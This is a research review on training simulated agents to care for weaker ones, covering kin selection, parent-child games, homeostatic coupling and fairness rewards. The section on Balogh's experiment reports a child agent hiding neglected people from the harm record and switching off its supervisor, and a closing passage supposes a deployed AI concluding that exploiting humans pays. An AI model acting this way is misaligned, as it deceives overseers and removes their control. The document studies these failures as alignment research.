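In Mohseni's model, an AI that gains nothing from humans leaves them enough to live well only if it cares about them. Hinton's example of such care is a mother with her baby. Parental care is the clearest natural case of a stronger agent serving a weaker one. A parent bird, for example, feeds chicks that give it nothing in return. Some researchers have let this kind of care evolve in simulations, and others have built kinship or a child's needs into agents' training.

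### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative at one's own expense. A gene for helping spreads if

$$rb > c$$

where *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* is the benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring. Relatedness, *r*, is roughly the chance that the recipient has inherited the same gene. It is one half between parent and child in most animals.

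Suppose a bird finds a caterpillar. If the bird eats the caterpillar, it will raise 0.2 more chicks later, on average. If it feeds the caterpillar to its chick, the chick will go on to have 0.6 more offspring. The bird's relatedness to its chick, *r*, is one half, and half of 0.6 is 0.3. This is more than 0.2, so selection favours feeding the chick. Selection would not favour feeding a niece, because *r* is one quarter and the same benefit would count for only 0.15. For an unrelated chick *r* is 0, so no benefit would be large enough.

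*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) cites the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's joke that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight first cousins. On average, a man shares half his genes with a brother and an eighth with a first cousin, so either group together carries as many copies of his genes as he does.

In the caterpillar example, relatedness (*r*) has to exceed one third. The coupling weight in the first feeding example had the same threshold because the arithmetic is the same. But a coupling weight is part of an agent's reward, while *r* only helps to predict which genes spread, whether the bird is attached to its chick or simply reacts to an open beak.

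Helpers also don't have to recognise their relatives if offspring stay near their parents, which biologists call population viscosity. Helping whoever is nearest is then enough.

### Feeding evolves without a reward

Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, tested whether parental feeding would evolve among simulated agents. Up to 2,500 agents live on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, where edible plants regrow. A neural network chooses each agent's actions and does not change during the agent's life. Agents receive no reward or score. An agent dies when its energy runs out and can reproduce once it has saved enough.

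Newborns start with 65 units of energy. Agents lose 0.1 units per step and 1 more for any action, so an infant that acts at every step and never eats dies after about 60 steps. Agents count as infants, and cannot reproduce, for their first 100 steps. Feeding transfers 20 units, the energy in one plant, to the agent directly in front. Since a birth uses 30 units of the parent's energy, one feeding uses two thirds of the energy needed for another birth.

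Each child has a single parent and gets a slightly altered copy of its network. Relatedness is therefore close to 1, and Hamilton's rule reduces to *b* > *c*. To raise *b*, Taylor-Davies and colleagues made life harder for infants but not for adults. In some runs infants got less energy from each plant, and in others their attempts to eat or move often failed. They ran each setting 20 times for 500,000 steps.

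In the harsher worlds, fed infants outlived unfed ones by a wider margin, and agents fed each other more and favoured their own children more. Taylor-Davies and colleagues measured this selectivity as the share of feedings that went to the feeder's own child minus the share expected by chance. For example, if the agent in front of the feeder was its child 50% of the time, but 70% of feedings went to the child, selectivity would be 0.2.

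Benefit and feeding were only loosely linked. Differences in the estimated benefit accounted for about 25% of the variation in the amount of feeding and 12% of the variation in selectivity (both on a logarithmic scale). The estimate of the benefit is also biased, because an infant that dies early has had less time in which another agent might feed it. Fed infants would therefore live longer on average even if the food did nothing. This bias is probably largest where many infants die young.

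Two control experiments give better evidence of kin selection. In one, agents could see which others were infants but not which were their own children. In the other, newborns appeared at random places instead of beside their parents. Both changes weakened the link between the benefit of being fed and how much and how selectively agents fed others. Random birthplaces weakened it more, so being born near parents mattered more than being recognized by them.

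Feeding brings these parents no benefit in their own lifetimes, so an experimenter could not test for final concern by taking a benefit away. Yet the parents do not respond to their children's welfare, because they can see where an infant is and whose it is but not how much energy it has. They therefore cannot choose to feed a starving child before a full one. Help that leaves the helper worse off is not enough to show concern for another's condition. The help should also change when that condition does.

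### Rewarding agents for living relatives

Abrantes and colleagues used learning in place of evolution, and rewarded agents for the survival of their genes. Each agent carries a genome, which is a list of numbers. At every step, agent *i* earns

$$r_i = \sum_{j\ \text{alive}} k(g_i, g_j)$$

where $k(g_i, g_j)$ is the fraction of genes that agents *i* and *j* share. The sum includes agent *i* itself. When it dies, it gets a final reward for all the relatives that will be alive afterwards, with later steps discounted.

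In the simpler of the two worlds, five founders, each with a different genome, start on a grid. A genome has a single gene, and children inherit an exact copy, so any two agents are either full kin or unrelated. Agents gather food, eat one unit per step and can attack a neighbour. Two attacks kill an agent, and the killer takes half the victim's food.

Behaviour went through four phases:

1. The agents learned to find food and attacked everyone they met.
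2. They gathered enough food to reproduce. Relatives now met more often, and killing within families reached its peak.
3. They learned to use the information about kinship that each agent receives. Attacks on relatives fell, and agents lived longer than in any other phase.
4. Old agents that could no longer reproduce let their young relatives kill and eat them.

To find out whether this sacrifice helped the family, Abrantes and colleagues blocked attacks within one family. That family became smaller, although before the fourth phase the same change made a family larger. The sacrifice helps because agents become infertile after 40 steps and die at 50, and until then an old agent eats food that a younger one could use to breed.

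The reward counts how many relatives are alive at each step, however short their lives. In the last phase, the population grew while the average lifespan fell. Broiler chickens have similarly become more numerous while living shorter lives.

### Shared genes as a coupling weight

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, reward agents for their relatives' payoffs instead of their survival. An agent's inclusive reward is

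$$r_i^* = r_i + \sum_{j \neq i} h(g_i, g_j)\, r_j$$

where $r_i$ is its own payoff and *h* is the fraction of genes it shares with agent *j*. This makes relatedness a coupling weight. The designer has given the agent final concern for its relatives, in proportion to how many genes they share.

Rosseau and colleagues illustrate this with two agents whose genomes are 1111 and 1110, so that *h* is three quarters. Suppose they play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3.

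| First player | Partner | First player's payoff | Partner's payoff | First player's inclusive reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 3 | −1 | 2.25 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −1 | 3 | 1.25 |
| Defects | Defects | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first player now gets more by cooperating, whatever the partner does. In general, cooperating changes the inclusive reward by *hb* − *c*, so it is worthwhile when *hb* > *c*, which is Hamilton's rule.

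In the first experiment, each of 64 agents had a different genome, covering every combination of six genes with two variants each. The agents could tell one another apart but could not see anyone's genes, so each had to learn by trial and error how to treat each other agent. They learned to cooperate with those who shared enough genes and to defect against the rest. For example, if helping reduces the helper's reward by 1 and increases the recipient's by 2.5, an agent should help the 41 others that share at least three of its genes and refuse the 22 that share fewer. With ordinary rewards, all the agents defected.

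The agreement with Hamilton's rule is unsurprising, because the rule follows from the reward. But the experiment shows that simple learners can work out whom to help without any information about kinship.

In the second experiment, agents could not tell others apart, so each agent used a single strategy with everyone. The agents were divided into eight groups of eight, and all members of a group had the same genome. Cooperation was more common when most of an agent's connections were within its own group and when the recipient gained more from help relative to what the helper lost. Some cooperation appeared even without the inclusive reward.

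Rosseau and colleagues also describe relationships that could not exist if agents were simply divided into teams. Suppose A shares 60% of its genes with B and 60% with C, but B and C share only 20% with each other. If food is scarce enough that agents help only those who share more than half their genes, Rosseau and colleagues predict that A will cooperate with both while B and C fight. A might then try to make peace between them, or join one to wipe out the other. They leave these predictions for a later experiment in Neural MMO, a survival game for many agents. Abrantes and colleagues had already tried partial kinship in their second world, where agents had 32 genes and two parents, but Rosseau and colleagues doubt that those results clearly show such relationships.

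A reward based on genes can also stay the same when an individual dies. One of the rewards that Rosseau and colleagues propose for Neural MMO counts each distinct genome once, no matter how many agents carry it. If one of two identical twins died, their relatives would lose no reward as long as the other twin survived.

### The parent in Daycare

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a large set of tests for learning agents. One of them is Daycare, a game in which kinship plays no part and the two agents, a parent and a child, have different abilities. They look for two kinds of fruit, which grow on trees and shrubs. The parent can pick from both and can eat either kind. The child cannot reach the trees and can eat only one kind. It knows which kind it needs, but the two look the same to the parent, so the child has to show what it wants, for instance by repeatedly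 trying to pick it.

A child that eats nothing for 200 steps has a tantrum and leaves the game for 100 steps, during which the parent gets no reward for eating. *Daycare*, the documentation for a 2026 version of the game in the PettingZoo software library, adds that the child succeeds in 30% of its attempts to pick from shrubs. It lists several ways to fail, such as both agents chasing the fruit that the child cannot eat.

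Agapiou and colleagues write that the parent has to learn to take the child's wellbeing into account, but it can earn its reward while doing very little of this. If the child never eats, it is present for 200 of every 300 steps, so a parent that ignores it loses a third of its own eating time. To avoid that loss, the parent only has to provide one suitable fruit every 200 steps. Both agents can see how long the child has gone without food, so a selfish parent could feed it just before the tantrum and spend the rest of the time eating. The child would earn more reward if it ate suitable fruit more often, but the parent, like Frean and Abraham's miser, gains nothing by giving more than the minimum.

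In Daycare, Agapiou and colleagues pair a trained parent with a pre-built child, which either persists until it gets help or gives up and looks elsewhere. They score the parent by its own reward, so the main score would not reveal that it had neglected the child. They suggest the pre-built agents' rewards as a secondary measure, which here would show how well the child ate.

In *Daycare*, a 2026 version from the research lab Softmax, people submit agents to a continuing competition. The child again cannot reach the tall trees, the parent does not know what the child likes, and the agents have no explicit way to communicate. The main difference is that the parent earns reward only when the child eats.

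This version gives the parent a motive to care for the child and tests only its skill at doing so. The parent never has to choose between its own meals and the child's, because it has none of its own. A high score shows that it can work out what another agent wants from how that agent behaves, which is a hard problem, but a low score may mean only that it failed to do this. The same skill would help an agent exploit someone, since a trader who can tell what a customer wants most can charge more for it.

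### A test of Hinton's proposal

In August 2025, Hinton began arguing that AI needs something like maternal instincts, and that November he said work on the idea had not really begun. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) reports an experiment in which the machine is the child rather than the mother, because Balogh argues that a machine has to learn care before it can act as a mother. A second network, the mother, supervises the machine's training and then leaves. The weaker agents that need care are other people in the simulated world.

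These people sometimes get thirsty, and the child has two steps to bring each of them water. It can instead earn a reward by working on its own task. The water may be poisoned, and replacing it takes a step. Serving someone clean water earns the child a reward of 3 as thanks.

Balogh first proves that care must come from outside the child's own objective. If the child learns only from its own reward, and neither that reward nor anything it observes depends on which outcomes count as harm, then swapping the labels "harm" and "no harm" would not change its training. The child therefore cannot learn to avoid harm as such. The proof uses only the basic formula for an agent's total reward, and Balogh adds that it does not rule out care arising from richer training.

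The token of thanks is one way to make the child's reward depend on other people, but it gives the child only an instrumental reason to help. The child will leave someone thirsty once the reward for its own task exceeds 3. A penalty raises that threshold without removing it. With a penalty of 10, the child neglects people once the task's reward exceeds 13, and with a penalty of 1,000, once it exceeds 1,003. As capability grows, Mohseni's fixed coupling weights fail in the same way. Both problems go away if the rewards from other goals have a limit. Balogh shows that a penalty above 2*M* is enough if the value the child puts on any action always lies between −*M* and *M*.

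Balogh's solution is a veto on harmful actions. The child learns to score each action from 0 to 1, based on the least harm it can still guarantee after taking that action. It may choose only among actions that score at least one half, or among the least harmful ones if none does. Within that set, it pursues its own reward. During training, the mother blocks harmful choices and takes the correct action herself, and the child learns to reproduce her judgements.

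The mother therefore passes on a measure of harm rather than a way of behaving. The measure has 27 values, one for each type of situation and action. These types include details such as how much time is left and whether the water is clean, but not people's names. An earlier version that learned names treated a new person incorrectly in a quarter to a third of cases. Values learned with two people produced no unsafe permissions in a world of 128 people.

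In the main test, Balogh removed the mother, moved the child to a larger world and raised the reward for its own task from 2 to 60 while it kept learning. In all five runs, the measure never permitted a wrong action. Harm stayed at 0.0118 events per step, a level no choice could have avoided.

That test used a measure that included later consequences. An earlier test, whose measure covered only immediate ones, did not meet the criteria Balogh had set in advance. One criterion was impossible to meet because it required less harm than was unavoidable in that world. But in one of five runs, the child also did avoidable harm. With poisoned water and two steps left, it worked on its own task, which hurt nobody immediately but left too little time to replace the water and then serve it.

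How much harm a child did also depended on where its information about harm came from. Balogh gave some children an action that hid a neglected person from the record. A child that learned from reports of harm used this action at almost every step, and someone was waiting for water in about half of those steps. Its reported harm was zero, but its real harm was 22 times the unavoidable level. A child that learned from the person's actual state did only unavoidable harm.

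In another experiment, the child kept learning in the same network layers that held its judgements about harm. After each proposed change, a rule checked whether every required judgement could still be recovered. If not, the rule made the change smaller or rejected it. All the judgements could still be recovered in three networks, though in one of them the rule rejected 72 of 120 changes.

The veto acts like an unlimited coupling weight on two harms, poisoning people and leaving them thirsty, and puts no weight on anything else that might improve their lives. Balogh supplied the definition of harm, and the main results assume a correct model of the world. When two people may ask for water at once, the old values allow the child to work for a step, which leaves it time to serve only one of them.

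Hinton's proposal concerns machines more intelligent than the people they look after. Balogh raised the child's reward but did not measure whether the child became more capable than its mother. The training also did not protect the mother. When the child could switch her off during training, it did so if the reward for its own task exceeded about 3.7, because she could then no longer interrupt it. Hinton also expects that a caring machine would not want to switch off its own care. Balogh's main results do not test this, because they rest on the assumption that the child cannot alter the veto.

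### Care for unrelated agents

Kin selection does not favour helping strangers, and the simulation results are mostly consistent with this. When newborns in Taylor-Davies's world appeared at random places, the infants near an adult were usually not its own, and adults' feeding depended less on how much it helped the infants. The agents of Abrantes and colleagues learned to spare their relatives while still competing violently with other families. Recognising kin made those other families disappear sooner, because members of a large family mostly met relatives that left them alone, and this made the family grow larger still. Rosseau and colleagues expect their agents to be indifferent to others that share none of their genes.

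People, however, also care for others who are not their kin. In *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, the psychologist Gopnik (2023) gives the examples of a mentor with a student and a husband whose wife has Alzheimer's disease. Gopnik argues that such relationships are inherently unequal because the carer has abilities or resources that the other person lacks. In Social Science Bites' *Alison Gopnik on Care* (2024), Gopnik also hopes that people can extend care to strangers on the other side of the world. The examples show that care can extend beyond kin in humans, but not that it would do so in a trained network.

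Care might spread to unrelated infants by mistake. If children usually stay close to their parents, a parent that feeds any nearby infant will mostly feed its own, but it will also feed a nearby orphan. An experimenter could test this in Taylor-Davies's world by swapping newborns between parents and hiding which infant belongs to whom. If the adults fed the foster infants as readily as their own, they would be responding to how young and how close an infant is. Such care might not last if foster infants were common, because selection would work against it.

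A designer does not have to wait for such mistakes. Genomes in Rosseau's experiments affect only the reward, so a designer could give a stronger agent and a weaker one the same genome, and they would be rewarded as if they were twins. Balogh's child treats strangers like the people it trained with because its description of each situation leaves out who they are. The forum post *Recreating the caring drive* sets the harder goal of finding training that reliably produces agents that care about others whose goals differ from their own. Rosseau's agents do not meet it, because the designer wrote the concern into their reward, and Balogh's child avoids harming people only because the veto limits what it can choose.

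## Rewards that depend on another agent's condition

Rosseau's agents care about others in proportion to the genes they share. A designer can instead tie an agent's reward directly to another agent's condition, such as its hunger. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested whether seeing that a partner is hungry is enough to make an agent share food, or whether the agent's reward must depend on the partner's hunger.

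### One agent with food and one without

Yoshida and Man based their game on experiments with capuchin monkeys, which share food through a mesh when only one of them can reach it. One agent, the possessor, always has food. At each step it either eats or passes food to its partner, which has no actions of its own. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step unless the agent eats or is passed food, and low energy stays low until one of those happens. The game ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

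The reward imitates homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature or blood sugar near a set point. A number called the drive measures how far an agent is from its preferred state, and the agent earns reward by reducing its drive. In this game the drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, so falling from high to low energy raises the drive by 2.94.

In two of the four versions, Yoshida and Man coupled the agents by adding half of the partner's drive to the possessor's own:

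$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + w\,D_{\text{partner}}, \qquad w = 0.5$$

| Version | Possessor sees partner's energy | Drives coupled | What the possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Hardly ever passed food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Hardly ever passed food |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passed food often, without knowing when the partner was hungry |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Passed food more selectively, when the partner was hungry |

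Without the coupling, seeing the partner's hunger made no difference, because under the rules the partner can do nothing for the possessor. An uncoupled possessor that eats at every step keeps its drive at the minimum and has no further reward to earn, so it loses nothing even if the partner starves and the game ends. Seeing hunger can matter to a selfish agent if that hunger will leave it worse off, as happens to the parent in Daycare.

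Unlike Taylor-Davies's parents, the possessor in the full version gives more help when its partner needs it more.

### How strong the coupling has to be

A calculation that looks one step ahead shows why a weight of 0.5 is enough. Suppose the possessor's energy is high and the partner's is low. If the possessor passes food instead of eating, it runs a 10% risk of going hungry, which costs 0.1 × 2.94 ≈ 0.29 in expected drive. The partner's drive falls by 2.94, which counts as 2.94*w* to the possessor. Passing is therefore worthwhile if

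$$2.94\,w > 0.29, \quad\text{or roughly}\quad w > 0.1$$

If both agents are hungry, eating would reduce either one's drive by 2.94, so *w* would have to exceed 1 for the possessor to do better by giving the food away. The threshold is also 1 if both are full, since eating would give each the same protection from a 10% risk. With *w* at 0.5, the best one-step rule is for the possessor to eat unless it is full and its partner is hungry.

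### Moving agents and emotional signals

In a second environment, the possessor has to carry the food to its partner, which is stuck at the left end of a row of five cells. The food is at the right end. Energy now falls by 0.003 per step, and a piece of food restores 0.1. The drive is the square of the distance from the set point, so too much food also raises it. Again, only coupled possessors kept their partners alive. A round trip takes about ten steps and no extra energy, and one piece of food replaces the energy an agent uses in 33 steps, so the possessor has time to feed both of them.

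In a third environment, both agents move around a field and can collect, eat and share food. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 cannot move until its partner feeds it, and accidents occasionally push an agent's energy that low. Only coupled agents learned to bring food to a stranded partner.

Here a selfish agent has only a weak reason to keep its partner alive, which is that it may later need rescuing. The chance of an accident is 0.05% per step, or about 5% over 100 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the agent gives little weight to what happens much later. If accidents were more common, selfish agents might learn to rescue each other too.

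All these possessors had direct access to the partner's energy, either as an observation or through the coupling. Yoshida and Man then replaced this direct access with an outward signal that stood in for facial expression. A fixed network, identical in both agents, turned each agent's energy into five numbers that the other could see. The possessor learned to work out its own energy from its own expression, then applied what it had learned to its partner's expression.

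With this method, coupled pairs in the row of cells survived for an average of 2,147 steps, and for more than 2,600 if the possessor could also use the partner's signal to choose its actions. Uncoupled pairs lasted about 350 steps, roughly the time an unfed partner takes to starve. Even coupled possessors whose decoder had never been trained kept their partners alive for 1,100 to 1,600 steps on average, though results varied widely between runs. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and do not explain it.

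The method assumes that both agents express hunger in the same way, and it ties the possessor's reward to the partner's expression instead of the partner's actual energy. Yoshida and Man did not let the possessor look away or change the partner's expression. If it could, it might reduce its drive without feeding the partner, much as Balogh's child hid neglected people from the record.

### Removing the coupling

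Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, repeated the comparison with an agent that does not learn. This agent simulates possible action sequences and chooses the one with the best predicted internal state for itself. In the coupled versions, the partner's distress, multiplied by a coupling weight, adds to the agent's own.

In the simplest test, the agent has one piece of food and an energy of 0.55, while its partner has 0.20. Eating the food leaves the agent with 0.79 and the partner with 0.19, while passing it leaves them with 0.54 and 0.44. The agent eats if the coupling weight is below about 0.91 and passes the food if the weight is higher. This threshold is much higher than 0.1, probably because Sanyal's agent is short of energy itself. It is closer to the threshold of 1 in Yoshida and Man's game when both agents are hungry, although the two models score actions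 differently.

Sanyal also built a corridor with food at one end and the partner at the other. The uncoupled agent fetched the food and ate it, while the coupled agent carried it to the partner. With coupling, the partner's final energy was 0.27 instead of 0.02, and the agent's was 0.605 instead of 0.745.

Sanyal then ran lesion tests, which disable one part of a system to find out what it does. A sham lesion, which left the coupling intact, did not affect helping. Helping stopped when Sanyal switched the coupling off or fed it an incorrect value for the partner's energy. Switching it off was bound to stop helping, because the partner could affect the agent's choices only through the coupling. The incorrect value is a more useful test, because it shows that helping depended on accurate information about the partner.

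Sanyal stresses that the agent tries only to improve its own state and has no separate goal of improving its partner's welfare. But that state gets worse when the partner is hungry, so the agent gives weight to the partner's condition even though the partner can do nothing in return, and this is enough for final concern, which does not require a separate goal.

When living and moving used little energy, the coupled agent helped at every weight tested from 0.25 to 1. When they used a medium or high amount, it never helped. Sanyal changed this energy use and the value of food together, so these runs cannot show whether the agent could not spare the food or could not deliver it in time. Either way, the agent had concern and still did not help, so a failure to help is weak evidence that concern is missing.

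### When only one side cares

The partners in these experiments cannot take advantage of the agent that feeds them. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, studied partners that can. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which agents choose actions by minimising a quantity called expected free energy. In these experiments that mostly comes down to maximising a weighted sum of payoffs:

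$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{own payoff} + \lambda\times\text{partner's payoff}$$

The empathy weight λ ranges from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for an agent that counts only its partner's payoff. Like Mohseni's alignment, it is equivalent to a coupling weight of λ/(1 − λ).

The agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. When two agents had the same empathy weight, both cooperated in about 20% of rounds at a weight of 0.3, 53% at 0.4, 83% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.7.

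With unequal weights, the less empathic agent exploited the other. An agent with a weight of 0.6 kept cooperating with a selfish partner that kept defecting, even though the cooperator predicted the defections almost perfectly. As a result, the cooperator earned almost nothing while its partner earned about 5 a round.

This follows from the payoffs. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers an agent's own payoff by 2 and raises its partner's by 3, so it is worthwhile if λ exceeds 0.4. Cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4, so it is worthwhile if λ exceeds 0.2. Such an agent is therefore more willing to help a partner that exploits it than one that cooperates. At λ = 0.6, being exploited scores 0.6 × 5 = 3, the same as mutual cooperation, while defecting in return would score only 1.

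Selfish agents that learned to predict their partners' behaviour still never reached mutual cooperation with each other, so prediction did not replace concern for the partner. Planning further ahead increased cooperation when the partner reciprocated. Against a partner that copied its last move, an agent with a weight of 0.3 cooperated 47% of the time if it considered only the current round and 95% if it also considered the next round.

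Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting an agent lower its empathy weight when its partner shows no concern in return. This would protect the agent from exploitation, but it could also lead a stronger agent to abandon a partner that has nothing to give. In Yoshida and Man's simulation, for example, the partner can only receive food, so it would have no way to show concern in return. The rule would avoid this problem if it withdrew help only from partners that could have cooperated but did not.

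### Rewards based on comparison

Other researchers have made an agent's reward depend on how its earnings compare with those of others. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model from economics in which people dislike unequal outcomes. In a group of *N* agents, agent *i* gets

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,\,0)$$

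The term with α penalises an agent for earning less than others, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy. The term with β penalises it for earning more, which they compare to guilt. Since agents rarely earn rewards at the same moment, the penalties depend on running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less.

Hughes and colleagues tested this in two social dilemmas with five agents. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and an area picked bare never recovers. Guilt was more effective in Cleanup and envy in Harvest, where a single envious agent was enough to improve the group's results. The improvement came from punishing agents that took too much, not from care for those who had less.

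Social value orientation, a measure from psychology, describes how someone prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express the division as an angle:

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\text{average reward of the others}}{\text{own reward}}\right), \qquad u_i = r_i - k\,\lvert\theta_{\text{target}}-\theta\rvert$$

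The constant *k* sets the penalty for missing the target angle. A target of 45° favours equal rewards, and 90° is altruistic. A target of 0° is meant to be selfish, though under this formula the agent also loses reward when others do well.

In McKee and colleagues' version of Harvest, groups with an altruistic target of 90° earned about 1,550 in total, compared with 670 at 45° and 590 at 0°. In Cleanup, only the 90° groups among these earned much, but populations with varied targets averaging 75° earned over three times as much. In the uniformly altruistic populations, a few agents got most of the reward. The angle measures only the ratio between the others' reward and an agent's own, so two agents are at 45° whether they earn 1 each or 100 each. An agent can therefore move towards its target by throwing away its own reward without helping anyone.

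Comparison can also give an agent a reason to do harm. Suppose a stronger agent has 10 and a weaker one has 4. The stronger agent can give up 1 to help the weaker one, which gains 3. The weaker agent can give up 1 to sabotage the stronger one, which loses 5. The table shows how each option changes the reward of the agent that takes it, with α at 1, β at 0.5 and *k* at 10 per radian.

| Reward | Stronger agent helps | Weaker agent sabotages |
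|---|---|---|
| Own earnings only | 10 → 9 | 4 → 3 |
| Coupling weight of 0.5 | 12 → 12.5 | 9 → 5.5 |
| Inequity aversion | 7 → 8 | −2 → 1 |
| Social value orientation, target 45° | 5.95 → 7.76 | −0.05 → 0.55 |

All three social rewards give the stronger agent a reason to help the weaker one, but the two based on comparison also give the weaker agent a reason to sabotage the stronger one. If the weaker agent got ahead, the stronger one would have a reason to sabotage it too.

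### Correcting comparisons between unequal agents

Demir and colleagues found this problem when they applied both comparison rewards to unequal agents. Suppose each agent in Coins with unequal rewards collects ten coins of its own colour. The advantaged agent earns 15 and the other earns 5. Inequity aversion penalises both for the gap, although neither has harmed the other. If the disadvantaged agent then takes one of the advantaged agent's coins, it gains 0.5 and the advantaged agent loses 3, which narrows the gap by 3.5.

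Their version of Harvest had ten agents, half of which earned 1.5 per apple and half 0.5. Agents could also zap each other, which removed the target from the game for 25 steps. With inequity aversion, the lower earners received such heavy penalties that they stopped moving. With social value orientation, the lower earners zapped the higher earners in particular, because this reduced the difference in rewards.

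Demir and colleagues made three corrections. They first rescaled each agent's running total $e_i$ by the lowest and highest values it had reached so far:

$$\hat{e}_i = \frac{e_i - e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max} - e_i^{\min}}$$

They illustrate this with two prisoners, the second of whom gets five extra years for an earlier conviction whatever happens. If both cooperate, the first serves one year and the second serves six. The first prisoner's possible sentences run from zero to three years and the second's from five to eight, so both score 0.67 after rescaling, and neither is penalised for the five-year difference.

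The second correction multiplies the social part of the reward by a number chosen for each type of agent. Demir and colleagues argue that agents with more influence on the environment should have a stronger duty to cooperate, just as richer people pay more tax. The multipliers they chose don't always follow this principle. In Harvest, agents with a wider zap got a larger multiplier than ordinary ones (6 versus 4 for inequity aversion). But in Coins, the agent that could change which coins appeared got 8, while its ordinary partner got 13.5.

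The third correction removes the need for each agent to know every other agent's rescaled total at all times. Each agent learns the totals of the agents it can see, and those agents share their latest estimates of the totals it can't see.

With these corrections, agents in Coins learned faster to collect only their own coins. In Harvest with unequal apple rewards, agents that earned less no longer singled out the higher earners. Demir and colleagues tested the corrections together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The third correction cannot explain the improvement in Coins, where every agent can see the whole grid.

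Rescaling removes a reason for sabotage, but it can also hide deprivation. A weaker agent that has only ever received very little scores 1 when it matches its previous best. A stronger agent at its own maximum also scores 1, so the formula gives it no reason to share. This is reasonable for judging whether each agent is cooperating. If the aim is to make the stronger agent look after the weaker one, the scale should be based on what the weaker agent needs.

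### Rewarding a group by its weakest member

A simpler rule gives every member of a group the reward of whoever did worst. *Incentivising cooperation by rewarding the weakest member* (2022) proposed it for both evolving and learning agents. The published version, *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member* (Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze, 2025), compared it with rewarding everyone according to the group's average or its best member. Four agents gathered food and could give it to one another.

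Groups of identical agents evolved with either the average or the weakest-member reward had the highest totals, which did not differ significantly between the two rewards. But with the weakest-member reward, agents got nearly equal amounts of food. When the reward depended on the best member, one agent got most of the food while the others kept out of its way or perhaps handed theirs over. Learning agents showed a similar pattern when one policy controlled all four.

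This rule avoids the sabotage in the earlier example because helping raises the lowest total from 4 to 7, while sabotage lowers it from 4 to 3. The rule also gives a stronger agent no credit for its own food unless that agent is the worst off, so it requires far more of the agent than a modest coupling weight does.

Schossau and colleagues gave all four agents the same abilities, so the weakest member was the one that had gathered least. If one agent could do little for itself, the others would have to learn to feed it before any agent could get more reward, and they might never learn to do so. Schossau and colleagues also leave open whether the rule would work in a group that included selfish agents.

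### Where the concern comes from

In all these experiments, the designer wrote concern for the other agent into the agent's reward or planning. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), an earlier account of the food-sharing experiments, concludes that agents need some motivation beyond their own homeostasis before they will share. Training could not have supplied that motivation, because it changed the agents' policies but not their reward functions. The experiments therefore show that concern can produce help once a designer has built it in, but not that concern can arise from selfish rewards.

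Albarracin and colleagues say the same of their own model. They suggest that an agent could adjust its empathy weight during an interaction, learn it over a lifetime or inherit it through evolution. Judging by their payoffs, evolution would often remove empathy, as in Mohseni's model of selection. Suppose half a population has an empathy weight of 0.6, the other half is selfish, and agents meet at random. The empathic agents would average about 1.5 a round, getting 3 with each other and 0 with selfish partners. The selfish agents would average about 3, getting 5 with empathic partners and 1 with each other.

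The empathic agents would do better than the selfish ones only if they met each other often enough. If 80% of each type's meetings were with its own kind, the empathic agents would average 2.4 and the selfish agents 1.8. Families that stay together can provide this sorting, but a stronger agent and an unrelated weaker one would need another source of it.

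## Proposals to train concern for weaker agents, and how to test for it

Yoshida and Man could include the partner's hunger in an agent's reward because they had defined hunger as a number. Nobody has such a formula for human welfare. Some proposals therefore try to make an AI treat weaker agents well through the other agents it learns alongside, while another relies on people's control over the AI.

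### Expecting to meet someone smarter

The forum user ozb suggests training an AI by reinforcement learning among agents of widely different intelligence, where nearly every agent can expect to meet a much smarter one eventually. Agents would have to cooperate to get food, and a group of weaker agents could defeat a stronger one. ozb hopes that agents would respect those less intelligent than themselves because they want the same from those more intelligent. *It's a 'superrational' extension of the proven optimality of cooperation* similarly argues that good behaviour is insurance against stronger agents.

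Suppose a strong agent can gain 2 units of food a day by robbing a weaker one, but about once in 100 days a still stronger agent arrives and takes 300 units from any robber. A robber then loses 3 units a day on average, which is more than it gains. If the strong agent comes to believe that these visits happen only once in 200 days, its expected loss drops to 1.5 units a day and robbery becomes worthwhile. An AI that keeps learning after its release might reach a similar conclusion about exploiting humans, because it would deal with them daily and might never meet a stronger AI that punishes on their behalf.

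The fuller plan in *More thoughts resulting from my previous post* gives each agent a "conscience", trained in the game, that chooses actions and can consult a language model. Developers could freeze the conscience after training and let only the language model keep learning. But the frozen conscience would still take advice from the language model, so its choices could change as that advice changed.

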